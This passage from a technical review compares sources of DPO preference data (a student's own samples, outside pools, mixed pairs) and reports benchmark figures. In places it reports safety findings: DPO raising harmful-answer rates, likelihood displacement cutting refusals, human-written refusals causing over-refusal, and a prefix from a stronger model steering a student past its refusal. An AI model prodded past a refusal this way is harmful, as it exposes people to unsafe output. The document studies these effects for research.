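The share of unsafe answers from Olmo 3 also rose during DPO, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), in both the 7B model that answers directly and the one that reasons first. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the direct model's share was 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% at the end of all training. The reasoning model used only Qwen3 pairs, while the direct model also used judged pairs. Adding judged pairs was not enough to prevent the decline in safety, but this result does not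 establish which kind of data is safer.

### When the student's own responses help, and when they backfire

Later work partly supports the case for using a student's own responses. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) had three students write 50 responses to each of 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, then selected pairs using one scoring model for helpfulness and another for harm. Compared with training on SafeRLHF's own pairs, training on these pairs cut the share of harmful answers on AdvBench from 66.3% to 58.1% for an Alpaca student and from 7.6% to 3.5% for Vicuna. A Mistral student's share was close to zero either way.

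The SafeRLHF pairs in this experiment all came from a single model, Alpaca-7B, so this result is not evidence against mixing. Those pairs were already close to the Alpaca student's own writing, so much of its 8-point gain probably came from having 50 candidates to select from. The benefit was also fragile. After further SFT on harmless instructions, students trained on the better data gave harmful answers 46% to 84% of the time, only 2 to 4 points below the students trained on SafeRLHF's pairs.

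Human-written refusals can cause the opposite problem, a student that refuses too much. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe two ways of making safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at the video platform Bilibili. When the pairs marked human-written refusals as preferred over the student's own responses, the student refused too often and forgot other abilities. They avoided both problems by using a system prompt to make the student write the refusals itself. They attribute the problems to the human refusals being text the student was unlikely to produce, but they give no figures.

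This failure looks like the opposite of what Wang and colleagues saw, but the same mechanism could produce both. If every chosen response is a refusal in unfamiliar wording, the easiest thing for the student to learn is to refuse. If chosen responses differ from rejected ones mainly in style, the student learns the style and keeps complying.

The strongest contrary result comes from models trained on their own responses, which were too similar to each other. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues had two models that were already fairly safe each write two responses per unsafe prompt. A judge preferred refusals to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs was meant only to teach refusal, but it cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on held-out prompts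 fell by similar amounts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Likelihood displacement lowered the probability of both, and some of that probability shifted to harmful answers. Training separately on pairs of non-refusals caused the same problem.

Unlike the student's own responses, human-labelled responses from a diverse set of other models did not have this effect in this experiment. Filtering also solved the problem. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least alike in the student's internal representations, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

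Wang and colleagues' students probably avoided this problem because each wrote several responses per prompt and a reward model picked the best and worst. Even so, a single model does not always produce responses that differ enough. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that when a Mixtral model reasoned about safety policies before answering, its sampled chains of reasoning were too alike to give DPO a useful rejected response.

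A developer can avoid pairs of near-identical responses by requiring a minimum difference in safety. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) sampled four responses to each safety prompt from the student and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them from 1 to 5. It kept a pair only if the best response scored above 3 and beat the worst by at least 1 point. That rule still allows pairs in which both responses are safe, such as one scored 5 preferred over one scored 4.

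## Should the student's own responses be in the pool?

Students trained on their own responses complied with the fewest harmful requests, but on ordinary prompts the best source depends on the student. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved about three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while a Mistral 7B model with much lighter training improved more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's as from its own. Nobody has fully separated the possible reasons for this difference. The best available predictor of which source will work better is how often the student's responses beat the pool's, which is easy to measure.

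### The case for on-policy data

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues made the early case for including the student's own responses. They compared supervised, contrastive and reinforcement-learning methods on toy problems and full-scale language models. They argue that sampling from the student and lowering the probability of bad responses both make training "mode-seeking", meaning that probability concentrates on some of the good responses instead of spreading over all of them.

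*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to keep refreshing the responses. Coverage is how likely the sampling model is to write the responses the ideal student would. Each round of training brings the student's responses closer to the ideal student's, so the next round's pairs have better coverage. A method that samples only from the starting model lacks this benefit and needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to get within an error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is large if the starting model's coverage is poor.

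That result comes from comparing fresh responses with stale ones from the same student. It doesn't cover responses from a stronger model, which may contain things the student would never write. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that preference training on fresh responses is still limited by what the student produces.

### Five students and two sources of pairs

Sun and colleagues compared the two sources directly. One of their students, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already gone through SFT and preference training. The other four had gone through only SFT, on the UltraChat dialogues: Zephyr (here the Mistral 7B model before its preference stage), Phi-2 2.7B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B.

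The pool data was the usual UltraFeedback pairs. For the on-policy data, the student wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both datasets, so the labels followed one standard. Each student trained for two rounds and could use either dataset in each round. When the second round used on-policy data, the updated student wrote new responses for it. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

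| Student | Start | Pool | Own | Pool, then pool | Pool, then own | Own, then pool | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

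Llama-3 did best with two rounds of training on its own responses. Zephyr did best when training on the pool first and its own responses second, and the reverse order was 11 points worse.

The three weakest students always did better with the pool, but the differences are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Pythia got slightly worse in the first round with either source.

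The comparison also gives the pool a small advantage, because each UltraFeedback pair includes the response that GPT-4 scored highest out of four, while the student's pair is just two samples.

Zephyr learned more from the pool than how to write better responses. When asked for a word to complete "She was wearing a ____ dress," it answered "Red" before DPO. After a round of DPO on the pool data, it suggested "floral" and added "Confidence: 95%". The percentage almost certainly comes from the UltraFeedback principle under which some models had to end their responses with one.

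### Diverse data first, better data later?

Sun and colleagues explain the results with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the student has learned little about what the preference model rewards and rarely writes a high-scoring response, so it needs diverse examples. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes good responses fairly often, and high-quality data helps it more than diverse data. By this explanation, Llama-3 started in the second stage, Zephyr reached it after a round of training on the pool data, and the other three models stayed in the first.

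To test this, they needed data that differed in diversity and quality but did not come from the student. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to every prompt and trained Zephyr on those pairs. The quality was higher than UltraFeedback's, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 58.8% of the time, after a correction for length. The diversity was lower by their measure, the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives to the two responses in a pair. During training, this difference stayed close to zero for Llama-3's pairs but varied widely for UltraFeedback's.

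| Zephyr's training data | Gain in the first round | Gain in the second round, after the pool |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's pool | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3's responses | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr's own responses | +5.6 | +12.5 |

The pattern fits the two-stage account, but the experiment changed diversity and quality together. Separating their effects would take a dataset that is both diverse and good, or one that is neither. The diversity measure also captures how much the two responses in a pair differ, not how varied the dataset is. UltraFeedback pairs responses from two different models, which probably gives a wider quality gap than two samples from Llama-3. Zephyr's first round may therefore show only that a student needs a clear quality gap within each pair, as Geng and colleagues found.

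Repetition could partly explain why a second round of training on the pool added only 3.0 points. There seems to have been only one UltraFeedback dataset, so the student probably saw the same pairs twice. When Zephyr trained on its own responses first, so that the UltraFeedback pairs were new to it, those pairs added 8.5 points.

One comparison in the table suggests that on-policy data has some value of its own. After the first round, Zephyr's win rate was 20.8%, a little below Llama-3's 24.6%, so its own responses were probably no better than Llama-3's. Yet they added 4 points more.

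### The boundary measurement

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for which source to use next:

1. Take 2,000 prompts and have the current student write two responses to each.
2. Take two responses to each prompt from the pool.
3. Have the preference model compare each of the student's responses with each of the pool's, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. Calculate the share that the student wins. Above 0.5, train on the student's own responses. Below 0.5, train on the pool's.

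The printed formula for this score has the pool's wins in the numerator, but the reported scores and conclusions make sense only if the student's wins are there instead. By the paper's estimate, the test takes about 3.2% as much compute as one pass of DPO over the full dataset.

The theory behind it starts from an ideal model $\pi_G$ whose probabilities match the preference model exactly:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

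Here $P$ is the probability that the preference model prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. A source of responses is a better stand-in for $\pi_G$ if it ranks responses in the same order as the preference model. Nobody can calculate the probabilities that a pool of 17 models assigns to responses, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source always gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. A source's ranking then matches the preference model's exactly when its own response wins, so its win rate measures how often the two rankings match. The assumption held for the students in 84% to 97% of comparisons.

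| Student | Score at the start | After a round on the pool | After a round on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The score picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, but nine of the 15 involved the three weakest students, for which the differences were small. For Llama-3 and Zephyr, where the differences were larger, it was right in five of six cases.

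The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Based on its boundary score of 0.58, another round on its own responses should have worked better, but the pool added 8.5 points and its own responses added 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons with the pool's chosen responses when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The boundary score is an easier test because it also counts wins over the pool's rejected responses.

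Length may have inflated some scores too. Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval grew from 824 to 1,903 characters after the pool round. If PairRM prefers longer responses, part of the rise from 0.40 to 0.66 reflects length.

A high score doesn't guarantee stable training either. Most results with SLiC-HF, another preference loss, followed the same pattern. But when Llama-3 trained on the pool and then on its own responses, its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%, despite a score of 0.66.

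### Prior training, capability or better samples?

"Stage" is a slightly misleading word for what the test measures because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the same student can be in one stage relative to one pool and in the other relative to another. For example, a student that beats UltraFeedback's 2023 models might lose to a strong recent model.

Capability might explain these results instead of the two-stage account. Llama-3 was the only student with earlier preference training, but it was also by far the most capable, so comparing these five students cannot separate the two explanations. Preference training alone does not seem to be enough, since Zephyr still gained more from the pool after a round of preference training on its own responses.

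In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the old pool with a single strong model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The student and Qwen each wrote five responses per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst from each source. A Mistral 7B model with only SFT, much like Sun and colleagues' Zephyr, gained far more from Qwen's responses than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it gained slightly more from their own. Llama went from 22.6% to 48.1% with its own responses and to 46.9% with Qwen's, while Gemma went from 47.9% to 68.4% with its own and to 65.8% with Qwen's.

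Response quality can't explain the results for Llama-3 and Gemma, because the reward model scored Qwen's responses higher on average. Someone using the boundary measurement would probably have chosen Qwen's responses for both. These results are the best evidence that a student with extensive post-training loses some performance when it learns from unfamiliar text. The loss is small, though. Llama-3's own responses led UltraFeedback's by 6.3 points in the earlier experiment, but led Qwen's by only 1.2 in this one. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different preference models and numbers of samples.

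The choice of outside model can matter more than whether to use one. Gemma reached 65.9% with responses from Llama 3.3 70B but only 57.2% with responses from Athene-70B, a model of the same size.

The number of samples also matters, because a student that writes two responses may produce two mediocre ones, while the best of 64 can be much better than its average. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B in seven European languages using 64 samples per prompt, pairing the best response with one scoring about two standard deviations below the mean. They repeated the training with responses from aya-3B and concluded that the gains depend on which model wrote the responses, not on their quality.

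Their results don't support so strong a conclusion. The outside model, aya-3B, is smaller and scores below EuroLLM in all seven languages, so quality was not equal. When EuroLLM trained on all the languages together, its own responses raised its average score by about 0.4 points, while aya-3B's responses raised it by about 0.2. The same study found no benefit from refreshing the responses during training, contrary to what the coverage theory suggests, but it tested this only in Danish and with 16 samples per prompt.

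The answer may also depend on the benchmark. Li and Khashabi propose that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. They report that their experiments support this. Sun and colleagues tested only on AlpacaEval 2, which is mostly open-ended, so their results may not carry over to a student meant for mathematics.

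A cleaner test would take one model before and after preference training, each time pairing it with an outside source whose responses win half the comparisons against the model's own. Any remaining difference between the two sources would then come from the student's training history, not from quality.

### One response from each source

A pool can also include the student alongside other models. He and colleagues tested this with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had no earlier preference training. For each prompt, they collected four responses from the student and four from other models. They kept the distribution of quality gaps the same in every dataset.

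Pairs with one outside response and one of the student's own worked best. They beat pairs of outside responses by an average of 1.38 points and pairs of the student's own responses by 2.56. Pairs of outside responses therefore beat pairs of the student's own by about 1.2 points, which fits the pattern for students with only SFT.

In the mixed pairs, either source could win. When He and colleagues fixed which source won, the results fell sharply:

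| Pairs | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Either source can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Student always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Student always rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

Always using the student's own responses as the rejected ones left the student slightly worse than before training. He et al. think it learned to recognize and avoid its own writing, which lowered the probability of everything it normally writes. The same design gave the worst safety results in *More is Less*. But it worked for Pan et al., whose student wrote new rejected responses at every step, which made DPO act like SFT.

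The Tülu 3 team had made a similar choice in 2024. Its pool held 22 outside models from ten series, ranging from InternLM2.5 1.8B and Falcon 7B to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B. The team compared three datasets built on the same prompts. The first took all its responses from the pool. The second, which *Tulu 3* calls strictly on-policy, paired each response from the student with one from the pool. The third combined the two so that every model, including the student, contributed equally. Including the student's responses improved the average score over using the pool alone.

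Only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs in the final data for the 8B model, about 7%, came from the on-policy set. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that replacing responses in 10% of pairs helped as much as replacing them in 20%. However, the Tülu 3 team didn't test pairs written entirely by the student, so the experiment supports adding the student to the pool but not using it alone.

The team also saw that a pool can become too weak for a larger student. The team's new data beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and by 3.3 for the 70B model. The team suspects that most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models less capable than the 70B student.

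### Letting a stronger model start the answer

In Wang and colleagues' method, InCo-DPO, Qwen2.5-72B writes the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens of each response and the student writes the rest. The student completes five responses per prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst.

A few tokens can be enough to change the whole answer. The student refused one request for an account of a specific event, but when given the opening "A few years ago", it described an event in detail. More generally, the reward for the first 100 tokens of a response correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the full response, though this figure is inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens.

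To check how natural a response is for the student, Wang and colleagues use a consistency weight from earlier work:

$$w = \big(r_1\, r_2 \cdots r_n\big)^{1/n}, \qquad r_t = \frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v} p_t(v)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p_t(v)$ is the probability the student gives to token $v$ at that position, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of the tokens the student would sample at that position. If the student gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, the denominator is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The ratio is then about 1.18 for the likely token and 0.29 for the unlikely one. The weight is the geometric mean of these ratios over the response, so a response that reads like the student's own has a weight near 1.

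| Responses for Gemma-2-9B-it | Consistency weight | Mean reward | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 0.91 | 0.147 | 68.4 |
| Qwen's | 0.54 | 0.151 | 65.8 |
| Qwen starts, Gemma continues | 0.90 | 0.150 | 71.9 |
| Gemma rewrites Qwen's response | 0.68 | 0.151 | 68.4 |

A short opening gave most of Qwen's advantage in reward with almost no loss of consistency. Llama-3 also improved, from 48.1% with its own responses to 50.6%. Tuning may account for some of these gains, because Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and opening lengths for their own method but used previously recommended settings for the on-policy runs.

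### What a developer can measure before choosing

The boundary score is the obvious starting point, with two changes. Comparing the student's responses only with the pool's chosen responses makes the test harder and might have caught Zephyr's exception. Controlling for length would keep the student from scoring higher just because its responses are longer. The score should come from the same preference model that will label the training data, because it reflects that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

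The consistency weight measures how closely responses resemble the student's own, which the boundary score misses. Qwen's responses would probably have beaten Gemma's in a direct comparison, but their weight of 0.54 showed how unlike Gemma's own they were. If a developer has only a dataset like that, the remedy is to run SFT on its chosen responses before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues did. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this approach for a vision-language model, after finding that DPO on another model family's data converged slowly.

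A developer should also check how much the student's own samples differ, because a student learns little from pairs of nearly identical answers. With InCo-DPO, raising Gemma's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 steadily widened the reward gap between the best and worst responses, but lowered the consistency weight from 0.91 to 0.86. The win rate peaked at a temperature of 0.7.

All these measurements go out of date as the student trains. Zephyr's boundary score crossed 0.5 after one round, so a developer who trains in rounds needs to measure again before each one. The order of the sources is also worth testing. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model, compares several ways of combining DPO on fixed data with DPO on responses that the student writes during training. A small trial of each source, scored on more than one kind of benchmark, is still the most direct test.
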